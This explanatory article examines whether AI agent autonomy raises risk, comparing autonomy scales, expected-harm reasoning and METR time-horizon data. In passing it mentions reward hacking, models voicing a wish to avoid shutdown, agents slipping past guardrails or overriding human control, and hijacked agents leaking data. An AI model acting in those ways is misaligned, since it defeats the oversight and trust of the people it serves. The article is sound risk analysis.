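# AI autonomy as a source of risk: decision errors, misinformation and security

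## What does it mean for an AI system to be more autonomous?

AI autonomy is the degree to which an artificial intelligence system works without a person directing, approving or checking what it does. It became a practical concern from late 2024, when companies began to sell AI agents. These programs, most of them built around a large language model, run code, send messages and change files for their users. Many researchers argue that such systems become more dangerous as people supervise them less. This claim is hard to test because a system that has become more autonomous has usually changed in other ways too. It may run on a newer model, have access to more passwords, or lack an automatic safeguard that an earlier version had.

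An invented example helps to separate these changes. A programmer at an online shop uses a coding model to repair the software that calculates refunds, and the model stays the same throughout. At first it only suggests edits. She pastes in code, it returns a corrected version, and she decides what to copy into the file. Next she lets it change files and run tests in a sealed test environment, which contains a copy of the shop's code and made-up customer records and has no outside connection. She gives it one small job at a time, and an approval prompt asks for her permission before every file change and command. Then she gives it the whole repair, switches off the prompts and lets it work alone for an hour. She can stop the run, and she can check a log afterwards to see what happened. Finally she gives it the same hour and the same instructions, but with access to the real customer database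 and the payment service that sends the shop's refunds.

### Agent, autonomy, capability, access and oversight

Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in different ways since the 1970s, and that leading companies still do. OpenAI's definition requires a system to accomplish tasks "independently", while Anthropic's requires the model to direct its own process and tool use. For questions of risk, a workable definition is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions, usually through software tools. Under this definition, the coding model becomes an agent when it can change files rather than only suggest edits.

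Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. The document divides an agent into four parts: the model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment where everything runs. The programmer changed the harness, the tools and the environment, but not the model.

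Autonomy is how much an agent does between points at which a person directs, approves or checks it. A coding agent with approval prompts on takes one consequential action per check, but with them off it takes as many as fit into an hour. A consequential action is one that changes something outside the agent's own working text, such as a file or an account, or sends a message. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a closely related definition, the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper emphasizes design because a developer can change how often an agent must stop without changing its model or tools. It also allows the "user" to be another AI system, so an automated reviewer could make an agent less autonomous under the paper's definition, but not under one that counts only checks by people.

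Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a property of the deployment, produced jointly by the model's behaviour, the user's habits and the product's design. In the example, a developer put approval prompts in and the programmer switched them off, so one product ran at two levels of autonomy on the same day.

Capability is how well a system performs a task, regardless of who supervises it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at the oil company ExxonMobil, compares an agent with an employee who could do a job unaided but must still seek approval. The framework rates every system on both what it can do and what it is allowed to do. Capability sets an upper limit on the autonomy a system is permitted, but does not determine how much it should have within that limit.

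Usage data provide weaker evidence that capability alone does not determine how autonomously a system works. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. Yet the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, since METR's measures how long a person would need and the other measures elapsed time. The trend in the Claude Code data is more informative. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, whereas one would expect jumps when new models came out if capability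 alone determined autonomy. The product and its users were also changing over those months, though, so the trend does not show what caused the growth.

Access is the data, accounts, tools and permissions that an agent can use. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call this "agency" and rate it on its own five-level scale. The levels, from lowest to highest, are working only on text that the user supplies, using safe local tools, reading from outside sources, making changes that are easy to undo (such as writing a draft), and making changes that are hard to undo (such as sending a payment). They argue that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action and not on who authorised it, so a mistaken refund is just as hard to recover if a person approved it.

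Some frameworks define autonomy separately from access, while others include access in the definition. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates the two, so a system may have permission to take part in an action and still need a person's approval before the action goes ahead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines each level of autonomy by the rights a system exercises with no human involved at the moment of action, so higher levels add tools, then actions, then delegation to other agents. If a company recorded only these combined levels, it could not tell after an accident whether the lack of supervision or the extra tool was to blame.

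Oversight is any means, human or automatic, of noticing, stopping or undoing what an agent does. It overlaps with autonomy, since an approval prompt is a form of oversight that also ends a stretch of independent work. But much oversight doesn't require anyone to be present. A filter that blocks deletions, or a backup from which the shop can restore its database, makes the agent's hour alone less dangerous without making the agent less autonomous. Human oversight can also change form. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users are more likely to let the agent run without approving each action, and also interrupt it more often. A programmer who watches for the whole hour, ready to interrupt, is a hard case for any definition, because whether she is checking the work depends on how closely she reads.

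The programmer made three different changes. Moving from suggestions to approved actions mostly changed the model's access, because it gave the model tools. Switching off the approval prompts raised its autonomy and removed a layer of human oversight, without changing its capability or access. Connecting the live database changed only its access. If money goes missing during the live hour but not during the sealed one, autonomy cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both. An approval prompt might still have prevented the loss.

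### Two scales of autonomy

Researchers have proposed many ways of grading autonomy, and two scales from 2025 can give very different grades. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade systems by how much the model controls what the program does next and how. At the lowest level, the model has no control, and the program just prints what the model writes. At the second, the model picks between branches that a developer wrote. At the third, it chooses which function to call and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it also decides whether to continue and which step to take next. At the top level, which they call a fully autonomous agent, the model writes new code and runs it. They use the scale to argue that risks to people rise with each level.

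Feng and colleagues grade the autonomy of AI systems by the user's role. An operator plans the work and asks the agent to do parts of it. A collaborator shares both the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any point. A consultant provides expertise and preferences while the agent plans and carries out most tasks. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for something consequential. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

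The coding model's position differs between the two scales. The last column of the table adds its level of access on Safin and Balta's scale.

| Arrangement | Control of program flow | User's role | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests edits | 1 (output only) | 1 (operator) | 1 (supplied text) |
| Acts after approval, sealed environment | 5 (writes and runs code) | 1 (operator) | 2 (safe local tools) |
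| Works alone for an hour, sealed environment | 5 (writes and runs code) | 5 (observer) | 2 (safe local tools) |
| Works alone for an hour, live data | 5 (writes and runs code) | 5 (observer) | 5 (costly to undo) |

On the program-flow scale, autonomy jumps when the model can run the code it writes, with or without approval prompts. On the user-role scale, the programmer is still an operator at that point because she plans the work and approves each action, and autonomy jumps when she leaves. Neither scale takes into account that the database is live.

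The coding agent with approval prompts is therefore at the top of one scale and the bottom of the other. Mitchell and colleagues might disagree, because their text describes fully autonomous systems as running their own code "beyond predefined constraints" and favours semi-autonomous systems that retain some human control, which an approval prompt would seem to provide. However, their table of levels contains no such condition. Feng and colleagues describe the reverse case, an agent that runs unsupervised in the background and whose only tool is a calculator. Its user is at most an observer, but if the model only calls the calculator, the agent reaches no higher than the middle of the program-flow scale. The two scales thus rank the calculator agent and the supervised coding agent in opposite orders.

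Feng and colleagues' user-role scale more closely matches autonomy in the sense of how much happens between human checks. The program-flow scale partly measures access, because the ability to run code is a tool that a developer can grant or withhold. The user-role scale is coarse, however. If the programmer had also handed over the planning and kept prompts only for consequential actions, she would have become an approver, one level below the top, even though the agent would still stop before every change to a file.

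Autonomy is also hard to measure. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, which avoids the cost and risk of running the agent on a task. Feng and colleagues reply that code does not capture how the user and the agent interact. They propose running the agent alone on a set of tasks, adding human help round by round until it reaches a chosen score, and basing its autonomy level on the least help it needed. But that level would depend partly on capability, because a better model would need less help and so get a higher level, even if its developer had built it to stop before every action. Lassiter and Bent say most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so this problem is common.

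### Expected harm

Whether autonomy makes the coding agent more dangerous depends on what counts as danger. The usual measure is expected harm: the average harm over many uses, taking account of how often failures happen and how bad they are. For an agent it breaks down into four factors:

expected harm = number of consequential actions × chance that each is harmful × chance that a harmful action is not caught × severity of a harmful action that is not caught

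"Caught" means that a person or a program stops the action, or undoes it before it does damage. Each factor covers only the cases left over by the factors before it, so severity is the average among harmful actions that were not caught, not among all mistakes. If the worst errors are also the hardest to spot, an average over all mistakes would understate the harm. The product also assumes that harm adds up action by action, so it misses the cases Mitchell and colleagues point out, where operations that seem safe one at a time can combine in harmful ways.

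Autonomy directly changes two of the factors. It raises the number of consequential actions, because an agent that doesn't wait for the programmer does more in the same time. It also raises the chance that a harmful action is not caught, if the programmer would have refused some of the actions she no longer sees. Automatic checks can offset part or all of that second increase.

The chance that a given action is harmful depends mostly on the agent's capability, and also on its access when that access exposes it to misleading or hostile material. The same model with the same files is no more likely to propose a bad edit when the prompts are switched off. The severity of the harm depends on access. In the sealed environment, the worst possible edit spoils a copy, but with the payment service connected, the same edit can send money to the wrong customers. Zheng and colleagues similarly distinguish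 reversible actions, such as a coding agent saving its changes to a version-control system that keeps every earlier version, from irreversible ones, such as an agent sending commands to an industrial chemical process.

A long unsupervised run can raise both the chance that each action causes harm and the severity of that harm, even if the model and its access stay the same. An early mistake that nobody corrects can cause errors in later steps, and an error found after an hour may have spread further than one found at once.

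Because the factors multiply, a very low value for one can offset a high value for another. Safin and Balta describe an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries to an internal page. It is highly autonomous, but it cannot alter any official record, so few of its actions could do much damage. In general, they recommend giving agents less access as supervision decreases. In practice, however, less supervised agents often need more access. For example, an agent that runs while its user is out cannot ask her for a password, so she has to store one in advance. Feng and colleagues list stored credentials among the security concerns of agents whose users act only as approvers.

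## What is the argument that risk rises with autonomy?

The argument that risk rises with autonomy predates the market for AI agents. Chan, Salganik and colleagues made an early version of it in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), when the public examples were experiments such as AutoGPT, a program that chained calls to the model GPT-4 to carry out a task on someone's computer. They urged researchers to anticipate the harms of such systems instead of waiting for them to happen. They expected companies to deploy these systems despite likely failures, because automation saves money and few rules prevented it.

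Chan and colleagues do not treat agency as something a system either has or lacks. They name four features that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective
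- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes up the results. A more agentic system would do all of this given only the topic. That would save the user the work of deciding which papers were relevant, but it would also take away their control over that decision.

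Several of the anticipated harms trace back to one of these features. A goal-directed system can find a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, which is called reward hacking. For example, a system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles and never finished the race. A system that plans far ahead may have an incentive to change people. A recommendation system that aims for long-term engagement, for instance, can increase it by shifting what its users like or believe. If many organisations each hand over a few decisions to systems that act directly, people may collectively lose control of important parts of society, even though no single organisation saw enough risk to stop.

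The evidence behind these predictions was thin, as Chan and colleagues partly acknowledge. They cite a rent-setting algorithm that may have raised housing costs across the United States, but they use it to show how small decisions add up, not as an example of a highly agentic system. The closest they come to evidence about agency itself is a 2022 experiment on reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for reaching goals. Perez and colleagues found that more of this training could make a language model more likely to express a wish to gain wealth or avoid being shut off. Chan and colleagues caution that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

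Autonomy is also only part of what they mean by agency. They say it corresponds most closely to directness of impact. They call factory robots autonomous but not agentic, because the robots work for long periods without an operator but affect little beyond the product they are making. Their paper is about four features that tend to arrive together, so it can't show that removing supervision alone makes a system more dangerous. They recommend developing ways to measure agency, so that researchers can study when it causes harm and when it is only correlated with harm.

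### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues cite this work and go further, arguing that developers should not build fully autonomous agents at all. They do not set out their argument in numbered steps, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Each step up their scale of agent levels moves some control over what the program does from people to the model.
2. The models are unreliable. They produce false statements that look correct, they behave inconsistently, and actions that seem safe one at a time can combine in harmful ways.
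3. People who keep control can prevent or correct some of these failures.
4. Therefore, risks to people increase with each level.
5. At the top level, the model writes and runs its own code, which could allow it to override human control, and the possible harms include loss of life.
6. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify these risks.
7. Therefore, developers should not build fully autonomous agents, and should prefer semi-autonomous ones that leave people some control.

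The first premise is true by definition, because the scale measures how much the model controls. Mitchell and colleagues never state the third premise in quite this form, but their argument depends on it. They support it with a false alarm from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the error was discovered only because people compared different warning systems. This is a good reason to keep a person between a warning and an irreversible act, but it gives little reason to think that an agent that chooses its own tools is riskier than one that picks between two branches of a program.

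The sixth premise is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which lists benefits at the top level of autonomy, including the complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on climate. Chan and colleagues note that autonomy also usually saves money, because a less agentic system by definition needs more human work. Mitchell and colleagues may mean that no benefit of full autonomy outweighs its risks, or that semi-autonomous systems could provide most of the same benefits. Both are plausible, but supporting either would take a comparison that the paper does not make.

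### How Mitchell and colleagues judged the risks

The fourth step, that risks increase with each level, rests on a review of documents. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about what agents are, what they can do, and what good or harm they might bring. Their sources included research papers, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies of deployed systems and news articles. They identified 14 recurring values: accuracy, assistiveness, consistency, efficiency, equity, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, relevance, safety, security, sustainability, trust and truthfulness. They then judged how more autonomy would affect each one.

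They used three labels, which can overlap. A risk is inherent if it comes from the underlying model and so exists at every level of autonomy. It is amplified if autonomy makes it worse. The relationship is countervailing if autonomy brings both new risks and new benefits. In the main text, nine of the 14 values have amplified risks with no countervailing benefit. The other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability) are countervailing.

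The table gives their verdicts on the four values closest to mistaken decisions, false information and security failures. It also includes the appendix's descriptions of the lowest and highest levels.

| Value | Verdict | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Inherent and amplified | People can easily check and fix errors | Agent acts on fictional scenarios that nobody can verify or correct |
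| Truthfulness | Inherent and amplified | People can check every output | Agent cannot tell truth from fiction |
| Safety | Amplified | Clear boundaries and comprehensive human oversight | Unbounded potential for harmful actions |
| Security | Amplified | Highly restricted access to other systems | Complete compromise of the system is possible |

Their reasons differ from one value to another. Inaccuracy starts in the model, but at higher levels of autonomy it can lead the agent to choose the wrong tool and cause further errors. False information also starts in the model, and an agent can spread it further by tailoring it to people's fears and posting it on several platforms. For safety, they worry that the agent can keep creating processes outside the limited scope of the guardrails people set. For security, they point to agents that handle sensitive data and connect to many systems without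 anyone monitoring them closely.

Mitchell and colleagues did not run any agents, count accidents or compare failure rates between levels, so "amplified" records their judgement that a risk grows, but not how much it grows or how often it leads to harm. Their judgements also differ in places between the main text, which classes equity as countervailing and humanlikeness as amplified, and the appendix, which reverses both. The paper offers its list of values as a starting point for ethical deliberation, and the list is more convincing as an account of what could go wrong than as evidence that risk increases with every level.

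The descriptions in the table also assume part of the conclusion. The lowest level looks safe because the appendix assumes that people oversee it closely, but the scale does not require this. For example, a website that automatically publishes whatever a model writes, with nobody checking the text first, is at the lowest level because the model has no influence over what the program does next. An agent that runs its own code and shows a person every result could easily spread less false information than this website.

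### Objections to the argument

Expected harm can fall even as the number of possible harms grows. Suppose the programmer at the online shop copies in the model's suggestions. The model's correction may be faulty, or she may paste it into the wrong place. If each failure happens once in 100 jobs and costs the shop $500, the expected harm is $10 per job. If she instead lets the agent edit the files itself, this rules out the pasting error but adds three new ways to fail, each of which happens once in 10,000 jobs and also costs $500. There are now four possible failures instead of two, but the expected harm has fallen to $5.15 per job.

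That result depends on the new failures being rare and cheap. If one cost $1 million, it would add $100 per job and reverse the comparison. Mitchell and colleagues could fairly reply that this is their point, since the harms that worry them most at high levels of autonomy are severe, including deaths. But then the argument needs an estimate of how likely those harms are, and the paper doesn't give one.

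A second problem is that the scale leaves out where an agent runs, so the coding agent in its sealed environment is at the top level even though it can do little damage. Mitchell and colleagues could rely on the stricter wording in their text, which would exclude an agent held within predefined constraints. This would protect their conclusion but make it much narrower. Few people would dispute that agents free of any effective limit are dangerous, and the argument would no longer apply to most agents that companies sell. Their discussion of safety offers a better reply, which is that an agent might find a way around a guardrail, including the sealed environment that limits the damage it can do.

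Several of the paper's examples of autonomy are really examples of access. In discussing flexibility, Mitchell and colleagues describe an agent that could drain its user's bank account because it is connected to the account to make purchases. Removing the connection would remove this danger at any level of autonomy. Requiring approval for each payment would also reduce it, so autonomy still matters, but the example does not show how much of the risk comes from autonomy and how much from access.

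The paper also does not weigh the errors an agent would introduce against the human errors it would prevent. Mitchell and colleagues do recognise that people are inconsistent, because of mood, hunger or lack of sleep, and that robots could spare people dangerous work such as defusing bombs. But a decision about whether to use an agent should compare the harm it would cause with the harm that would happen without it, so an agent that makes mistakes could still be the safer choice.

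This objection has limits, because agents often do more work than the people they replace. Suppose the programmer makes 100 changes a week and 3% of them are faulty, while an agent makes 1,000 and 2% are faulty. The agent is more accurate, but it produces 20 faulty changes a week while she produces three. Whether that is worse depends on how many faulty changes get caught and how useful the extra 900 changes are.

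Mitchell and colleagues' reasoning about security suggests that risk jumps at the fifth and last level of autonomy. They say that at the first four levels developers control the code an agent can use and can therefore mitigate security problems, for example by blocking communication with third parties. At the fifth level, they say, the agent can create breaches that the developers did not foresee. The paper's appendix describes a more gradual rise, in which tools already open several routes for attackers at the third level and long chains of actions allow more sophisticated attacks at the fourth. The gradual version seems more accurate, because an outsider who hijacks an agent to steal confidential information needs the agent to be able to send messages, but not to write code. Developers also keep some control at the fifth level, since a firewall outside the agent's computer can block traffic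 whatever code the agent writes.

The third premise, that people who keep control can prevent or correct failures, has become less secure since 2025, partly because of a paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), two of whom co-wrote the 2025 paper. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that people who use agents for a long time lose the skills and attention needed to oversee them. It is a position paper that draws mostly on earlier research into automation and other AI tools, so evidence about agents is still limited. If its argument is right, semi-autonomous systems offer less protection than the 2025 paper assumed.

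This does not make full autonomy safer, and the 2026 paper does not defend it. The paper recommends that developers design agents that keep overseers engaged, and that employers rotate staff and maintain their skills. Its argument also adds a way for autonomy to increase risk over time. If the programmer lets an agent do her repairs for a year, she may catch fewer of its mistakes by the end than at the beginning, even if the agent and her instructions stay the same.

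### Replies and rival positions

Feng and colleagues accept that autonomy can amplify the harms of AI, but they reject the idea that it inevitably grows with capability, because they define it as a matter of design. They illustrate this with one agent that uses the same model and tools at different levels of autonomy to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user does the research while the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports when asked. At the middle level, the agent plans and does the research, but asks the user which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable.

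On this view, whether to build a highly autonomous agent depends on the task. Feng and colleagues recommend the lowest level of autonomy for high-stakes work that requires expertise, and say that even a fairly weak agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. They propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. Regulators and other developers could use these to assess the agent's risks. This is more practical than a ban based on a single scale, but it relies on the chosen level staying in place. The programmer switched off her approval prompts in a moment, and the financial pressures that Chan and colleagues describe give companies a reason to do the same.

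Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that safety depends on restricting AI systems' capabilities. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that society should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They clarified their position later that year in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so there are many opportunities to shape them after a system has been built. In their view, many limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also think people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals people want them to have. Such control does not seem particularly hard to them, and they think it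 requires no scientific breakthrough.

Control of this kind does not require a person to approve each step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation could lose control of AI, treats the risk as far more serious but also presents limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures as alternatives to step-by-step approval. It adds that these are useful only if people can still constrain the system when conditions change. Another option is a safe fallback. The University of York gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that slows down and pulls over when it can no longer continue safely. A fallback may be much harder to provide in other settings. The vehicle needs only a few tens of seconds to pull over, whereas a ship might need to keep operating for days to reach a port.

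If limits outside the agent become stricter as it gains authority, risk need not rise with autonomy at all. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that help run computer networks and cloud services, build this idea into their definition of an autonomy level:

level *k* = (tools for reading, tools for making changes, mandatory gates)

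A gate is a check that the agent cannot bypass. It can be a person's approval, an automatic test of whether a change breaks company policy, or a rule that the change must first run on a small part of the system and be undone if errors appear. If an online service slowed down after an update, the agent could investigate and propose reversing the update, but the reversal would have to pass these checks before it took effect.

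It is less clear whether such gates work well enough. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run systems continuously. They also warn that the reliability of a network-checking tool doesn't show that an AI agent can use it safely. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that control is not particularly hard therefore has the least support for agents that can make changes, which are also the ones that could do the most damage.

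Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Mitchell and colleagues less than it first appears. Mitchell and colleagues also call for clear boundaries and reliable ways to override an agent. They want people to be able to say "no" when an agent goes wrong, which is much less than requiring people to approve every action. The two groups mainly disagree about whether outside limits will work once an agent can write its own code. Evidence about how often agents get around such limits would do more to settle this than further argument about levels of autonomy.

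Some people defend fully autonomous systems. Mitchell and colleagues mention the views that building complete agents would help scientists understand human intelligence, and that strong AI could counterbalance human error and irrationality. Others hope that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can do, would help solve problems such as climate change and hunger, and bring large economic gains. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig has argued that AGI would be fully autonomous. If so, a ban on full autonomy would also ban AGI.

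Mitchell and colleagues answer that if developers do build AGI, they should build it without full autonomy, because people should always keep some control. This is a reasonable answer to those who want AGI for its benefits, since an AI system could help with climate research while people decide which of its proposals to carry out. But if Totschnig is right, AGI without full autonomy is impossible, and Mitchell and colleagues would have to oppose AGI itself. Their answer also doesn't address the point about human error. If people make worse decisions than the system in some area, Mitchell and colleagues would need to show that the failures people prevent by keeping control are worse than the ones they cause.

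## How do an agent's mistakes add up when no one checks each step?

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks, because a long task gives it many chances to make one. In the simplest model, a task consists of *n* steps, and the agent gets each step right with probability *q*, whatever happened on the other steps. Nobody repairs an error, including the agent, so the task succeeds only if every step does. Two steps both succeed with probability *q* × *q*, and each further step multiplies the result by *q* again:

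chance that the task succeeds = *q*ⁿ

If the agent at the online shop gets 99% of its steps right, it completes a 10-step repair 90% of the time, a 100-step repair 37% of the time and a 500-step repair less than 1% of the time. To complete the 500-step repair even half the time, it would have to get 99.86% of its steps right.

These figures change a lot if the programmer, an automatic test or the agent itself notices and fixes a share *r* of the errors before they do damage. The chance that a step leaves a lasting error then falls from (1 − *q*) to (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*). The results below apply this to an agent that gets 99% of its steps right.

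| Steps | Average number of errors made | Success, no repair | Success, half of errors repaired | Success, 90% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

With the approval prompts switched off, the programmer no longer makes their share of these repairs. Five separate 100-step jobs contain five errors in total on average, the same as one 500-step job. So in this model, a long unsupervised run is worse only because errors that a check would have removed stay in the work.

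The formula also covers only whether the result is flawless, and leaves out how severe an error is, which depends on the agent's access.

### Ord's constant failure rate

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so the simple formula is hard to test. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced the number of steps with the time a skilled person would need for the task. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of that human time. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, just as a radioactive material decays. The interval is the agent's half-life, and it equals the agent's 50% time horizon:

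chance of success on a task of length *t* = (½)^(*t* / 50% horizon)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. More generally, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed more reliably. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or a little under a third. This makes sense because an agent that gets through each of three equal stretches 80% of the time gets through all three about 51% of the time. For 90% success, the task must be about a seventh as long as the 50% horizon, and for 99%, about a seventieth.

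Ord based the model on METR's measurements. He drew exponential curves over the results for six agents and found that they fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, which have two adjustable parameters instead of one. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He did not formally compare the fits statistically, and he called the results "merely suggestive".

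### Testing the model on METR's figures

METR gives an agent tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The agent works alone and attempts each task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time human experts need. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts 80% success, so it is an estimate that depends on the curve's shape.

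A horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. METR (2026) has tried to correct the misreading that it is the length of time an agent can work unsupervised. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person two hours, or go wrong, within half an hour.

The table compares Ord's prediction with METR's estimates for three of Anthropic's models.

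| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon estimated by METR | Ratio of METR's two figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 52 min | about 70 min | 0.10 |

The first two pairs come from METR's original task suite and the third from a larger suite that METR introduced in January 2026. Switching to the larger suite raised the 50% estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%, according to METR (2026). The 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 is the uncorrected 80% horizon, calculated from a note on modelling choices by METR (2026), which gives a corrected horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes and says this is 9% higher.

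Ord's model fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly well and the two newer models badly. If Opus 4.5 failed at a constant rate, it would complete 94% of 27-minute tasks, but METR's curve gives 80%, which means more than three times as many failures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, had already reported a similar gap. Its 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate predicts a factor of only about three.

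All these estimates are uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Newer models have not provided a clearer test. METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic built in early 2026, but its 50% horizon is above 16 hours, a range METR calls unreliable. In November 2026 METR published further evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people much longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should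 make the 50% horizons of strong models easier to estimate.

### Why the 80% horizons are so short

One likely cause is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore mostly reflected differences between tasks, and only partly luck on a particular attempt.

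A mixture like this can hide a constant failure rate. If an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 40 hours on the other half, nearly all of its failures on short tasks come from the harder half. On tasks of several hours, it fails almost all the harder ones but still completes most of the easier ones, so its overall success rate levels off near 50%. The mixture's 50% horizon is just under four hours, for which Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 76 minutes. The true figure is about 43 minutes, even though the agent fails at a constant rate on every task. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

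METR's method of fitting curves widens the gap. The standard curve puts an agent's chance of failing a very short task near zero. Agents do occasionally fail such tasks, and these failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested the effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for a 50% horizon of 9 hours, so a few failures on easy tasks account for much of the discrepancy.

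Those failures are still real, and they matter to anyone who uses the agent. An agent that sometimes gets a two-minute job wrong for no obvious reason is a problem for the programmer at the shop, regardless of how it affects METR's curve. The trouble is using a single curve to draw conclusions from those failures about tasks that take hours.

A mistake in METR's calculation also affected the figures for Opus 4.5. Until March 2026, the calculation included a term that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. METR published both Opus 4.5 figures in December 2025, so the mistake explains some of the gap between them. It can't explain the gap for Opus 4.6, because the figures in the table come from the corrected calculation.

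Finally, nobody knows exactly how long the tasks take people. METR estimates that 80% of timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When a task has no timed attempt, researchers estimate its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. If a supposed 30-minute task really takes two hours, the agent will often fail it and so appear unreliable on half-hour tasks. A rough correction for this noise reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from 0.10 to 0.17, about halfway to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.25. METR warns against relying on these exact numbers, because the correction extrapolates from what happens when researchers add more noise.

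Difficulty for AI systems also rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, but difficulty rose steeply beyond 30 minutes. An agent could therefore have the same chance of error on every step and still not fail at a constant rate per minute of human time.

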